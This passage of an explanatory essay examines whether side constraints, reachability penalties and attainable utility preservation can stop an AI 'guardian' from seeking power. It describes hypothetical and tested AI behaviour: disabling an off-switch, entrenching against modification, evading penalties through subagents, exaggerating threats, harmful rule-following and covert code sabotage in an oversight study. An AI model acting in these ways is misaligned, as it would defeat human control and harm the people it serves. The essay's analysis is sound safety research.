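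### One bridge and three uses of a valley

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between minimising rights violations and treating rights as limits on each person's conduct. Suppose a mob is about to burn down a neighbourhood in revenge for a crime, and someone could calm it by punishing a person they know to be innocent. A theory that told everyone to minimise the total number of rights violations, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", would favour punishing that person. His own theory treats rights as side constraints, so nobody may punish the innocent person, even to stop the mob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a starker case, in which A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z.

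The same choice can arise in the valley. The town can still pick a forest, a farm, a lake or a housing estate, and the power company is about to build a dam that would leave only the lake. Suppose the company can bring in its machinery only across one bridge. The guardian could destroy the bridge, which would rule out the housing estate for good but save the forest and the farm.

A guardian that maximises human options destroys the bridge, because that leaves three uses open instead of one. A guardian that must keep at least two uses open does the same. A guardian under a side constraint leaves the bridge alone, even though the company will then close three options, because the constraint covers only options the guardian closes itself.

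The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a position in between. *Rights as Goals* (Sen 1985) and related work count respect for rights among the goals by which people should judge outcomes. In such a goal-rights system, someone may violate a right to prevent something worse, but the violation still counts against the act, and it can count for more when they commit it themselves than when someone else does. The system also covers more than what the law allows. Gotoh, in *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism*, points out that people with the same right can differ greatly in how far they can exercise it. A guardian using this approach would ask whether the town could afford to plant a forest as well as whether it had permission.

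The guardian could also give extra weight to the options it closes itself. At double weight, destroying the bridge counts as a loss of 2 and leaving it counts as a loss of 3, so the guardian destroys it. At quadruple weight, it leaves the bridge standing. But a large enough threat always overrides this kind of limit, so the guardian would still destroy the bridge if the dam threatened six uses.

### Why allow the worse result?

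It seems odd to forbid an act because it is bad if the ban allows more acts of the same kind. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives.

Nozick answered that people are separate. If I have a tooth out to avoid worse pain later, I both suffer and benefit, but if someone punishes an innocent person to calm a mob, that person suffers for the benefit of others. As Essential Scholars (2022) explains, side constraints protect people's capacity to form a plan for their own life and act on it, which is also a large part of why options matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nozick made his task too easy by supposing that his opponents believe in a social being whose gains make up for its losses, when they might just think it rational to keep total losses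 low.

Nozick's answer also fits the bridge badly, because the town that loses the housing estate is the same town that keeps the forest and the farm. The guardian isn't sacrificing one person for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nozick himself saw that a ban on sacrificing people for others doesn't rule out forcing things on them for their own good. To rule that out, a right must protect people's choices, including choices that leave them worse off. A guardian would need this stronger constraint, because it could claim that almost anything it did was for humanity's own good.

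In one chapter, Nozick allowed people to cross some moral boundaries without consent if they fully compensated the people affected. A guardian with that permission could take one control from people and give them two others in exchange. It would then be trading options again, and would have a reason to acquire things to trade.

A more practical argument for constraining an AI is that people can check its actions more easily than its justifications for them. Destroying the bridge makes sense only if the company would have built the dam, nothing milder would have stopped it, and the guardian has measured the town's options correctly. The townspeople may be unable to check any of this, but they can easily see whether the guardian has destroyed a bridge.

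But restraint can leave humans with fewer options. In the lever example, if the controls obey humans, a ban on taking them leaves humanity with 5 expected bits instead of 10. With the bigger threat and the more effective guardian, the ban leaves humans with 2 bits, when they would otherwise have about 5 even after losing whatever the guardian takes. The ban loses them nothing in the version where taking even the first control loses more than it saves.

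The figure of 10 bits holds only if the guardian is certain to obey once it has every control. Suppose it obeys with probability *p*, and people otherwise lose everything. Letting it take all ten controls is then worth 10*p* bits, so the ban is better if *p* is below one half. People who put *p* at 90% would give up 4 bits by imposing the ban.

### What an agent did with someone else's sushi

To obey a rule against reducing options, an AI must be able to tell which reductions are its own doing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several ways of doing this in small grid worlds. Their agent maximises

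task reward − β × (average loss of reachability).

For every possible state of the world, the agent compares how easily it could get there now with how easily it could get there from a baseline. It ignores gains and averages the losses. Suppose a room contains two vases and so has four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable (both vases whole, and only the other vase broken), for an average loss of 1/2. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for an average loss of 3/4.

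The number β sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task reward, which makes this method closer to Sen's position than to Nozick's. Krakovna and colleagues wanted that flexibility. An agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable couldn't cook an omelette, however large the reward, because it couldn't unbreak the eggs.

They tried three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

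In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. An agent whose penalty also counted delays in reaching a state behaved as follows:

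| Baseline | The sushi | The vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it off the belt, so the person can't eat it | Rescues it |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Rescues it, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise | Leaves it alone | Rescues it |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent interferes because eating is irreversible. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't return to any state in which the dish exists, and it counts this as a loss even though someone else caused it. An AI can interfere for the same reason whenever it compares the world with a fixed past state while people make irreversible choices. A guardian with this baseline would have a reason to stop the council from planting its permanent forest. Krakovna and colleagues expect maximising empowerment to encourage interference too.

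The inaction baseline solves this problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would also have broken, so rescuing it departs from the baseline. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by letting the vase break. A guardian that had repaired a flood wall at the town's request might have a similar reason to breach it afterwards. The agent didn't let the vase break when the penalty ignored delays and counted only losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

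With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts, so the penalty gives it no reason to undo the action later. To catch delayed harm, such as the harm from putting a vase on a moving belt, the agent also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing more.

This baseline works less well when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Similarly, if a guardian ran a city's power grid and doing nothing would cause a blackout, it would not be penalized for cutting the power to one district. The more people depended on the AI, the less this baseline would restrain it.

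The researchers also tested whether the agent would disable an off-switch that could end the run before it reached its goal. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses of reachability, but not when it covered gains as well. A rule never to reduce options resembles the penalty that covers only losses, so it may not stop an AI from entrenching itself unless the rule counts the ability to switch the AI off as a human option. Penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

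These agents measured what they could reach themselves, but a guardian would have to measure what people could do. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. A guardian would have to estimate how billions of people would behave without it, and errors in that estimate could make harm it caused appear to be someone else's doing.

### Standing by

A side constraint permits harm by omission. Nozick accepted this for people. On his view, everyone has a right not to be attacked, but a right to protection has to come from some special arrangement, usually a contract. A guardian under the same kind of constraint could let a pathogen spread around the world without breaking the rule.

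Nozick's constraint on killing covers only unprovoked killing. A guardian modelled on it could therefore use force against an attacker, but couldn't harm a bystander to stop one. Being able to use force would make the guardian more useful, but it would have to judge who was attacking whom. If it saw the dam as an attack on the town, it could treat many people as attackers and use force against them.

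Another response is to let the constraint give way in extreme cases. Nozick left open whether it should give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024) describes a popular moderate view on which the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for helping them, but not infinitely stronger. On this view, it's wrong to kill one person to save one other, but it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million.

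This exception brings back much of the original problem for a guardian. If the guardian may take control when humanity's survival is at stake, and also aims to protect humanity, it has a reason to prepare by gathering information and resources. It would also have to decide when the exception applied. Someone who believed Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis might think it applied most of the time.

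The line between acting and standing by is also hard to draw for a machine that people rely on. If a guardian has run the town's flood pumps for ten years, switching them off could count as flooding the town or as no longer helping it. An agreement can settle this by requiring the guardian to run the pumps until someone else takes over. But designers would have to write such duties one at a time, and they could miss some.

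### A rule against small risks

Almost any action has some chance of closing someone's options. D'Alessandro points out that an AI forbidden to take any risk of serious harm couldn't act at all, so its designers would have to choose an acceptable level of risk.

Jackson and Smith show why this is difficult in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose one may shoot a murderer but never an innocent person, and nobody knows for certain whether this skier means to kill. A natural rule allows the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, say 5%.

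Now suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten a different group, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

A guardian could exploit the same gap. Twenty actions that each have an independent 4% chance of permanently closing an important option would each pass the test, but together they have a 56% chance of closing at least one. Applying the threshold to the combined risk of everything the AI ever does avoids this but is very restrictive. If each action carried a risk of one in a thousand, the guardian would have to stop after 51 actions.

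One reply to the case of the skiers is that each skier has a separate claim not to be shot if innocent, so a risk to one shouldn't be added to a risk to the other. This is plausible for two strangers on different slopes, but less convincing for a guardian whose actions all put the same people at risk, because those people have good reason to care about the total risk.

A threshold also gives no guidance when every available action is above it. D'Alessandro gives the example of an AI that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction. A simple ban treats the two alike, so designers would need to rank violations. They would then need to decide how a small chance of a terrible violation compares with a large chance of a minor one, and no theory of how to do this is widely accepted.

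### Does a trip to the shops harm thousands?

Even if an action has no obvious risks, its effects spread. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use this fact to argue that ordinary moral constraints forbid almost everything we could do.

Driving to the shops slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child at a different moment, so a different child will be born, who will help and harm people and have descendants who do the same. Suppose a trip eventually causes 1,000 harms and 1,000 benefits of equal size. If harms count twice as much as benefits, the trip scores −1,000. Different people will be harmed if the driver stays at home, but the driver will only have allowed those harms, which on this view is much less serious. The driver should therefore stay at home, and for similar reasons should do as little as possible.

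A strict rule against reducing human options would have the same result. A guardian that cured a disease would change who met whom, who got which job and who was born, and some people would have fewer options than they would have had without the cure.

MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. That would be an odd solution for a guardian AI, because it would restore the kind of far-reaching goal that the constraint was meant to replace.

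The philosopher Unruh offers a more useful reply, which D'Alessandro considers correct. Unruh holds that if an action doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Before the driver sets off, the trip is as likely to spare any given person a distant harm as to cause one, so the constraint doesn't apply, though it still applies to firing a gun into a crowd, because that raises the risk to the people in it.

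*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an online essay, objects to the argument's idea of causation. Its author says that their mother's decision to marry their father caused their birth in the sense that matters morally, but that her schoolteacher did not, even if the author would never have been born without that teacher.

Both replies work well for people, who can't foresee the distant effects of a shopping trip. A superintelligence might foresee some of them. If it could tell that a change to the railway timetable would probably lead to the closure of a particular village's only school, the change would raise the villagers' risk as judged beforehand. The better a guardian became at prediction, the more actions its constraint would forbid. Its designers might therefore limit the constraint to serious losses, such as the loss of someone's life or vote.

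### D'Alessandro's dangerous rule-follower

Rules against causing harm might even make an AI dangerous. D'Alessandro's main example starts with the moderate view that harms count for much more than benefits of the same size. Creating a person causes both the pains and the pleasures of that person's life, so on this view creating people is wrong unless the pleasures in a typical life are vastly greater than the pains. An AI that accepted this argument might notice that people planned to use it to settle the galaxy or create huge numbers of digital minds, and conclude that it was going to help commit an enormous wrong.

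The AI's next step would depend on how its rule treated its future conduct. If it had to minimise the number of wrongs it would ever commit, it might kill or disable about 10¹⁰ people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more later. If it also had to avoid committing wrongs along the way, it might instead persuade a few powerful leaders that people should stop having children.

Referees suggested that such an AI might refuse to help or switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that developers would probably replace an AI that ignored their requests, and might have built it so that it couldn't shut itself down. The referees also doubted that an AI would feel responsible for what a later version did. D'Alessandro argues by analogy that someone who learns that brain surgery will turn them into a murderer would surely feel a special responsibility to prevent those murders.

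The example is less of a problem for a limit on closing options, because human extinction would close nearly every option people have. Killing everyone would directly break the limit. Persuading everyone to stop having children might not break it, since people would be making the choice themselves, but a guardian whose rule gave no special weight to pain would have no obvious reason to try this.

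The point about future conduct is harder to answer. Suppose the town decides to remove its guardian's limit so that the guardian can help build the dam. A guardian that had to ensure it never closed human options would foresee that its altered version would close three. It could prevent this by closing one now, the town's option to alter it. The limit would then give the guardian a reason to entrench itself. Several philosophers defend a rule of this kind for people, holding that someone should commit a smaller violation now if that is the only way to keep themselves from committing larger ones later.

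A rule that covered only the present moment would have the opposite weakness. The guardian could obey it today while building a subagent (another machine or program that acts in its place) that has no such limit. The guardian could also rewrite its own instructions before tomorrow.

A better rule might count the guardian as closing options itself if it builds or directs a subagent to close them, or if it removes its own limit. The guardian would have no duty to stop other people from changing it. This follows Nozick's treatment of A and W. If people remove the limit, that is their act, and the guardian has no right to resist it.

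A clever AI might still look for loopholes in its rules. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, D'Alessandro agreed with a reader that powerful AI could be prone to unpredictable rules-lawyering. Its behaviour would depend on both the text of its rules and how it understood ideas such as harm and coercion.

D'Alessandro examined other moral theories and thought some were even less safe. One holds that a million deaths are no worse than one, because no single person suffers a million deaths. Some of its supporters would decide which group to save by flipping a coin weighted by the size of each group. If an AI had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, this method would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction. D'Alessandro thought libertarian theories like Nozick's might avoid some of these problems, but wasn't sure an AI following them could stop a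 hobbyist from making a deadly virus in a garage.

### A small job inside hard limits

D'Alessandro considers building an AI that follows its moral theory unless doing so would break a hard safety rule. One worry is that the AI might have no coherent way to proceed if the theory and the rule conflicted, for example if the theory required it to campaign against having children and the rule forbade this.

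This is less of a problem for an AI with a small job. Suppose a guardian only checks orders for synthetic DNA. It may not seize a laboratory, exceed its budget or build subagents. If it can't do its work within these limits, it can stop and report the problem without breaking a rule or neglecting a wider duty. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two Gemini models took far fewer shortcuts when they had an approved way to report obstacles.

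The wording of the job still affects whether a guardian has a reason to seek power. A guardian told to let no dangerous order through would benefit from access to every laboratory's records and would have a reason to test the limits placed on it. One told to compare each order with a list and pass any matches to a person would have little use for more power, but it would miss any danger that wasn't on the list.

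### Protection on request

Designers could also have the guardian protect people only when they ask. Consent changes what Nozick's constraints allow. For example, a boxer who agrees to a match gives up the right not to be hit by the opponent. People could lend a guardian some of their controls, as Andrea lent Bob her keys. In the lever example, if the controls obey humans, lending four of them raises the expected total from 5 bits to 7 and leaves people with the other six controls.

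Krakovna and colleagues describe a simple form of this limit, developed by Zhang and others (2018). The agent may change some features of its surroundings freely but must ask a supervisor about changing others. It can then do its routine work on its own, while people decide about anything more serious.

But requests can conflict. The town might ask the guardian to stop the dam while the company asks it to protect the building site. One solution is to let people lend the guardian only powers they already have. The council could then ask it to enforce a planning decision, but not to destroy someone else's bridge.

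People may also ask for help too late, since an attack that took only minutes might leave them no time to agree on a request. They could give the guardian permission in advance, for example to disconnect a hospital's computers from the internet if malware began to spread, and cancel that permission whenever they liked.

A guardian that already wanted to protect people might talk them into asking for protection. It could exaggerate threats, or mention only those it could stop. Requiring a request is therefore a better safeguard if the guardian has no goal of protecting people until the request gives it that task.

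Nozick's own account of the state suggests how protection on request could still lead to dominance. He imagined people without a government buying protection from competing agencies. The agencies agree on ways to settle disputes, since customers prefer not to pay for constant fighting, and any agency outside these agreements is at a great disadvantage. Nozick argued that the resulting network could then control how others used force against its clients, and so become a minimal state, without violating anyone's rights. Some anarchists replied that the agencies in the network could keep competing with one another.

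An AI guardian with more clients would see more attacks and could learn to stop them sooner. People would then have good reasons to choose the largest guardian, so guardians might have less competition. If ten people each lent one guardian a control, nobody would have a control left to take the others back. To prevent this, designers could limit how many controls a guardian may hold at once, even when people offer it more.

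## Can penalising the AI's own gain in power remove the drive?

A limit on how many controls a guardian may hold needs someone to enforce it. Designers could instead penalise the guardian for gaining power, so that it has less reason to seek more. A scheme called attainable utility preservation (AUP) does this by penalising changes in what an AI is able to do.

### A charge for changed abilities

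Turner and colleagues set out AUP in *Conservative Agency*. Designers give the agent a task and a list of auxiliary goals, which it isn't supposed to pursue. Before each action, the agent works out its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal, both if it acts and if it does nothing for one step. Its reward is then

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

*R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *Q*ᵢ is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The division expresses the change as a share of the agent's total ability, and λ sets how heavily that share is penalised.

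Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves its attainable utilities at 0.9 and 0.6. Shoving a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, would leave them at 0.9 and 0.1. The change is 0.5, which is one third of the 1.5 total for doing nothing. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for the shove is about 0.22, so the robot will walk around the crate unless the shortcut is worth more than that.

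The auxiliary goals can be random because many goals depend on the same things. A jammed crate hinders any goal that involves crates, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

However, the formula measures what the AI can do, while people care about what they can do themselves. Turner discussed this difference in 2021 on AXRP, an AI safety podcast. A robot's possible actions are much easier to list than a person's. And if people can still correct the robot, they can use it to achieve at least as much as the robot can. The case for AUP therefore assumes that people keep control of the AI, and a power-seeking guardian would threaten that control.

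AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because avoiding an off-switch is a large gain compared with being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues found that a penalty on losses alone fails to catch this behaviour.

### From gridworlds to the Game of Life

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent avoided all five side effects when it had 30 random auxiliary goals, and in a separate test five goals were enough. An agent without the penalty jammed a crate, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch.

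An agent using a simpler version of AUP, which compared outcomes only one step ahead, also disabled the switch. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step at a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch gives an attainable utility of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch afterwards, so the measured gain is only 1. The successful version compared attainable utility several steps later, when an agent that had waited would already be off, and so measured a gain of about 250.

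The penalty can also stop useful work. Reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary ability to zero, so the agent earned 1 − λ for reaching it. That reward is 0.33 at λ = 0.67, but it is negative when λ is above 1, and the agent then never reached the goal.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to a harder setting based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent earned reward for adding grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers separately scored how badly it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a small neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number.

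| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells, simple version | 28% | Higher |
| Add grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Add grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A single arbitrary goal was surprisingly effective. Turner and colleagues suspect this worked because wrecking a pattern makes most goals harder at once. But they tested the agents in the same worlds where they had trained them, and when they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving altogether. The score also covered only damage to patterns, and the agents had no chance to gain power over anyone.

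Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combined AUP with the theorems on power-seeking. Since then, researchers have borrowed the idea more than they have scaled it up. One obstacle, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), is that such measures require observing the state of the world, which an AI working in an open environment can't do. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi adapted AUP to use the agent's beliefs about the world instead, but notes that the signals it relies on work for chat-length interactions and that agents working for hours would need much richer data.

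Others have replaced the measure of ability with judgments of behaviour. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses small classifiers to steer agents as they play text games, and assesses them on four kinds of power-seeking. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept AUP's formula but compared the scores that several weaker AI overseers gave to an action and to a cautious alternative. Their system raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones. In a coding test, they secretly told a stronger model to sabotage about half of its most thorough solutions. With no penalty, 55% of the accepted solutions were sabotaged. With a target of 5%, 5.0% were, but the share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A guardian might seize control only once, and λ would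 rise too late to prevent it.

### Charging the AI for getting better at its own goal

In 2020 Turner proposed a version of AUP for much more capable AI. The worry was that such an AI would find ways to gain power without increasing its measured power. If the only auxiliary goal were survival, for example, the AI might become far better at its own task while its measured ability to survive stayed the same.

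Turner's remedy was to drop the auxiliary goals and measure the AI's ability to pursue its own goal. An AI that seeks power as an instrumental goal wants to get better at its own goal, and it can't do so without raising this number, so the gap should close. The penalty becomes

λ × max(0, *V* after acting − *V* after doing nothing) / (*V* now − *Q* of doing nothing now),

where *V* is the AI's attainable utility for its own goal.

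This penalty leaves out an action's immediate reward. An AI that makes paperclips is not penalised for the clips it makes today, but it is penalised for building a second factory that would let it make more next year. It is also not penalised for losing ability, so it can follow a modest plan or use up an opportunity that comes only once. The penalty is divided by what the AI would lose by waiting one step. A superintelligence may already be so close to the best possible result that any further gain would be tiny, and dividing by another tiny number keeps the penalty from disappearing.

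In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with this penalty resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less. The simpler version of AUP resisted at every λ up to 1.

For a guardian whose goal is to preserve human options, though, the new version penalises becoming better able to preserve them. Suppose its reward counts a town's options each year, and it repairs the town's flood wall. The repair raises the total reward it can expect from then on, and the penalty treats this as a gain in power, even though the guardian is no stronger than before. The penalty would also apply if it taught people to repair the wall themselves. The original AUP, with auxiliary goals unrelated to the town, separates the guardian's strength from the town's safety more cleanly, but it has the gap that Turner wanted to close.

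### What a charge does to the ten controls

In the lever example, a charge on power can produce surprisingly abrupt behaviour. Take the milder threat, where safety starts at 50% and rises by 5 percentage points per control, and suppose the controls obey humans. They still add to the guardian's power, because that depends on what it could do with them if it stopped obeying. With a charge of *c* bits per control, the guardian's score for taking *k* controls is

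10 × (0.5 + 0.05*k*) − *ck* = 5 + (0.5 − *c*)*k*.

Each control adds 0.5 bits of human options, so the guardian takes all ten controls if the penalty for each is below 0.5 and none if it is above 0.5. A designer who raises the penalty only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51, moves the guardian from taking all ten to taking none. No penalty will reliably make it take four.

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) describes a small game with the same kind of jump. It measures one agent's power over another by how much harm the agent could do if it turned hostile for a single step. A player can choose a move worth 3, which a hostile partner could reduce to 0, or a move worth 2, which the partner can't reduce. With a penalty of λ per unit of the partner's power, the first move scores 3 − 3λ and the second scores 2, so the player switches to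 the second at λ = 1/3. In a larger version with five such moves, each step to a safer move lowers the reward by half a point, but reduces the partner's power by less than the previous step did. The player therefore moves to safer choices one step at a time, at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 2/3 and 1.

A guardian will stop partway for similar reasons if later controls help less than earlier ones. Suppose the first control adds 9.5 percentage points of safety, the second 8.5, and so on down to 0.5 for the tenth. All ten together still bring safety to 100%, but the first is worth 0.95 bits, the second 0.85, and so on down to 0.05 for the tenth. The guardian takes controls until the next one is worth less than the charge.

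Even without diminishing returns, designers can get the AI to take some controls but not all of them by raising the penalty with each one. If the penalty is 0.12 bits for the first control, 0.24 for the second and 0.36 for the third, then the fourth is just worth taking at 0.48, but the fifth isn't at 0.60.

| Value of each further control | Charge per control | Controls taken | Expected human options |
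|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.4 | 10 | 10 bits |
| Constant | 0.6 | 0 | 5 bits |
| Constant | Rises by 0.12 each time | 4 | 7 bits |
| Diminishing | 0.4 | 6 | 9.2 bits |
| Diminishing | 0.6 | 4 | 8.2 bits |

By the guardian's own measure, every row but the first leaves people with fewer options than they could have. The designers accept that loss because the guardian may not always obey. They could instead tell the guardian to allow for its own disobedience, but a guardian confident in its obedience would put the chance of disobeying near zero. A penalty doesn't depend on that estimate. It also makes sense for the penalty to rise with each control the guardian takes, because people would need the last few to take back the others.

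### Power that belongs to a subagent

Stuart Armstrong raised the most serious objection to AUP. The penalty covers what one agent could do. If that agent builds a subagent, the subagent can become very powerful without much change in the first agent's measured abilities, so the penalty may not apply to this gain in power.

In the lever example, a penalty of 0.6 stops the guardian from taking any controls. But if the guardian can build a machine that takes all ten, and the penalty applies only to controls the guardian holds itself, it can raise human options from 5 bits to 10 without being penalised. A higher penalty doesn't help, because the guardian itself still holds no controls.

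Even if building a powerful servant counted as gaining power, Armstrong argues, the first agent could build a subagent that isn't its servant. The subagent could share the same task and also keep the first agent's measured abilities steady, by helping it or holding it back as needed. The first agent could even stop acting for good. It would then receive no further penalty, because its behaviour would never differ from the baseline of doing nothing.

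Turner questioned why the AI would build a subagent if the penalty measured the AI's ability to pursue its own goal. To keep that measure low, the subagent would have to stop the AI from getting better at achieving its goal. Armstrong responded that the AI doesn't need to keep its own ability to act, as long as the subagent achieves the goal. The AI could also arrange the construction so that pausing at any point left its prospects about as good as continuing, so even building the subagent would incur little penalty.

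Turner largely accepted this. The two agreed that the root of the problem is that an AI can restrict its own future actions, while attainable utility assumes it could always switch to the best plan. Turner still thought the measure of inaction had a flaw that a better design might fix, as better designs had answered earlier objections. By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner was more doubtful, and leaned towards thinking there is no clean way to stop an AI from wanting power while it maximises a utility function.

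Nayebi deals with subagents by requiring every one to inherit the same five objectives word for word. In order of priority, these are deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, limiting impact by a form of AUP, and doing the task. This works while designers control what the AI can build. But someone could alter a subagent, and Nayebi proves that no general method can decide whether any given agent will ever misbehave. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a subagent could wait until the check was over before misbehaving.

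A guardian could also create things other than machines, such as a company it helps found or a plan that a government adopts. A rule that made subagents inherit a penalty wouldn't apply to people who chose to follow the guardian's suggestions.

### Knowledge, gifts and emergencies

Some kinds of power, such as knowledge, are hard to penalise even when only one agent is involved. Attainable utility assumes the best possible plan, whether or not the AI has found it, so an AI could read every biology textbook and become far more dangerous without changing its attainable utility. Designers could instead use the AI's own estimate of what it can achieve, but that would also penalise harmless learning, such as how to forecast floods two days earlier. It would also miss anything the AI learned while doing nothing, because the do-nothing baseline would include the same knowledge.

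The auxiliary goals determine which abilities the penalty covers. Tarsney shows in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no ranking of positions by power fits every goal, so no list of auxiliary goals can be neutral. If few of the goals would benefit from influence over people, the guardian can acquire such influence with little penalty.

The penalty may not apply to power that people hand over. If the council gives the guardian control of the flood gates without being asked, the guardian ends up with them whether it acts or not, so there is no difference to penalise. If the guardian talked the council into it, the penalty should apply, but only if the comparison looks far enough ahead to include the council's vote. AUP also doesn't penalise dependence that grows while people forget how to run the gates. Heitzig and Potham's remedy of making an AI plan for its own breakdown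 is better suited to that problem.

The original AUP has a further fault here, because it also penalises losses of ability. Suppose the flood danger has passed and the guardian's control of the gates no longer makes the town safer. Handing the gates back would reduce what the guardian can do, so it would be penalised for returning them but not for keeping them. If the council took them back itself, the guardian would let it, because resisting would bring a larger penalty than doing nothing. Similarly, in the off-switch test, the agent let people switch it off but had no reason to switch itself off. A guardian with this penalty could keep every emergency power that nobody remembered to take back. Turner's later version avoids this because it doesn't penalise losses.

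Li and Dennis found that the timing of the penalty also matters. If agents counted one another's power only at the start of a task, then after one of them failed, the rest would go back to trusting each other completely. The penalty therefore has to apply in every situation, including those that should never have arisen.

In an emergency, the restraint can leave people with fewer options. Under the lever example's worse threat, where safety starts at 20% and rises by 16 points per control, each of the first five controls is worth 1.6 bits if they obey humans. A charge of 0.6, which kept the guardian from taking anything under the milder threat, now lets it take five controls and make everyone safe. This is useful if the guardian has judged the danger correctly, but if it has overestimated the danger, it takes five controls needlessly. Designers who fear such mistakes might set the charge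 at 2, but if the threat is real, humans are then left with 2 bits instead of 10.

AUP has particular trouble with disasters that would also disable the AI. If a pathogen would kill the people who run the AI's power stations, the AI would lose almost all its abilities by doing nothing. Stopping the pathogen would then count as a huge change from the baseline, so the penalty that makes the AI accept shutdown would also apply to saving its operators.

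Turner told AXRP that such measures would have a lot of trouble when an AI must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on what people really want. Turner had earlier accepted that AUP restricts well-meaning agents as much as bad ones, and so probably prevents an AI from stopping every hostile superintelligence before it can act. If humanity needs a guardian that powerful, the guardian can't also have an effective penalty on gaining power.

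### Capping power from outside

People could instead limit the guardian's money, computers or access to machinery, whatever its goals. Such a limit doesn't rely on the AI to measure its own power honestly. It can also cover subagents. For example, a limit on the electricity entering a building applies to every machine inside, whoever built it.

In the lever example, with controls that obey humans, a cap of four controls gives humans 8.4 expected bits under the worse threat. Under the milder one it gives them 7, the same as when they lend the guardian four controls. The guardian's opinion of the danger doesn't affect these results. But the guardian would still gain 0.5 or 1.6 bits from a fifth control, so it has a reason to get around the cap. A penalty on power reduces that reason, and the cap still holds if the penalty has a loophole, so designers could use both.

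Capping what an AI can work out is harder than capping its budget. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study AIs that judge their actions only by outcomes, using an imperfect description of what people want. In their model, acting at random does little harm because causing a catastrophe takes skill, but a capable enough AI causes one by pursuing the flawed description too well. In one example, an AI that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for having few outages, so it loosens the safety settings that trigger protective shutdowns, which makes a huge blackout more likely.

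Marklund and colleagues prove that between these extremes there is a level of capability at which an AI does better than no AI, even if it is given only a very rough description of what people want. They call this Goldilocks' law. In practice, developers limit capability by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by ending its training early. Both methods restrict how much the model learns about its surroundings, so they also limit the power it gains through knowledge, which AUP misses. But the theorem doesn't specify the right level, and a guardian that knows less will also miss some threats.

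People can change both caps and charges. Turner compares the limit on an AI's impact to a knob, and expects competing companies each to turn it up a little further than their rivals. Even if most companies were careful, the least careful one would determine how much risk everyone faced. A company whose guardian kept missing threats because of its cap would have a defensible reason to raise the cap, and the guardian would have a strong incentive to report those misses in detail.

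## Do thresholds, satisficing and time limits remove the drive?

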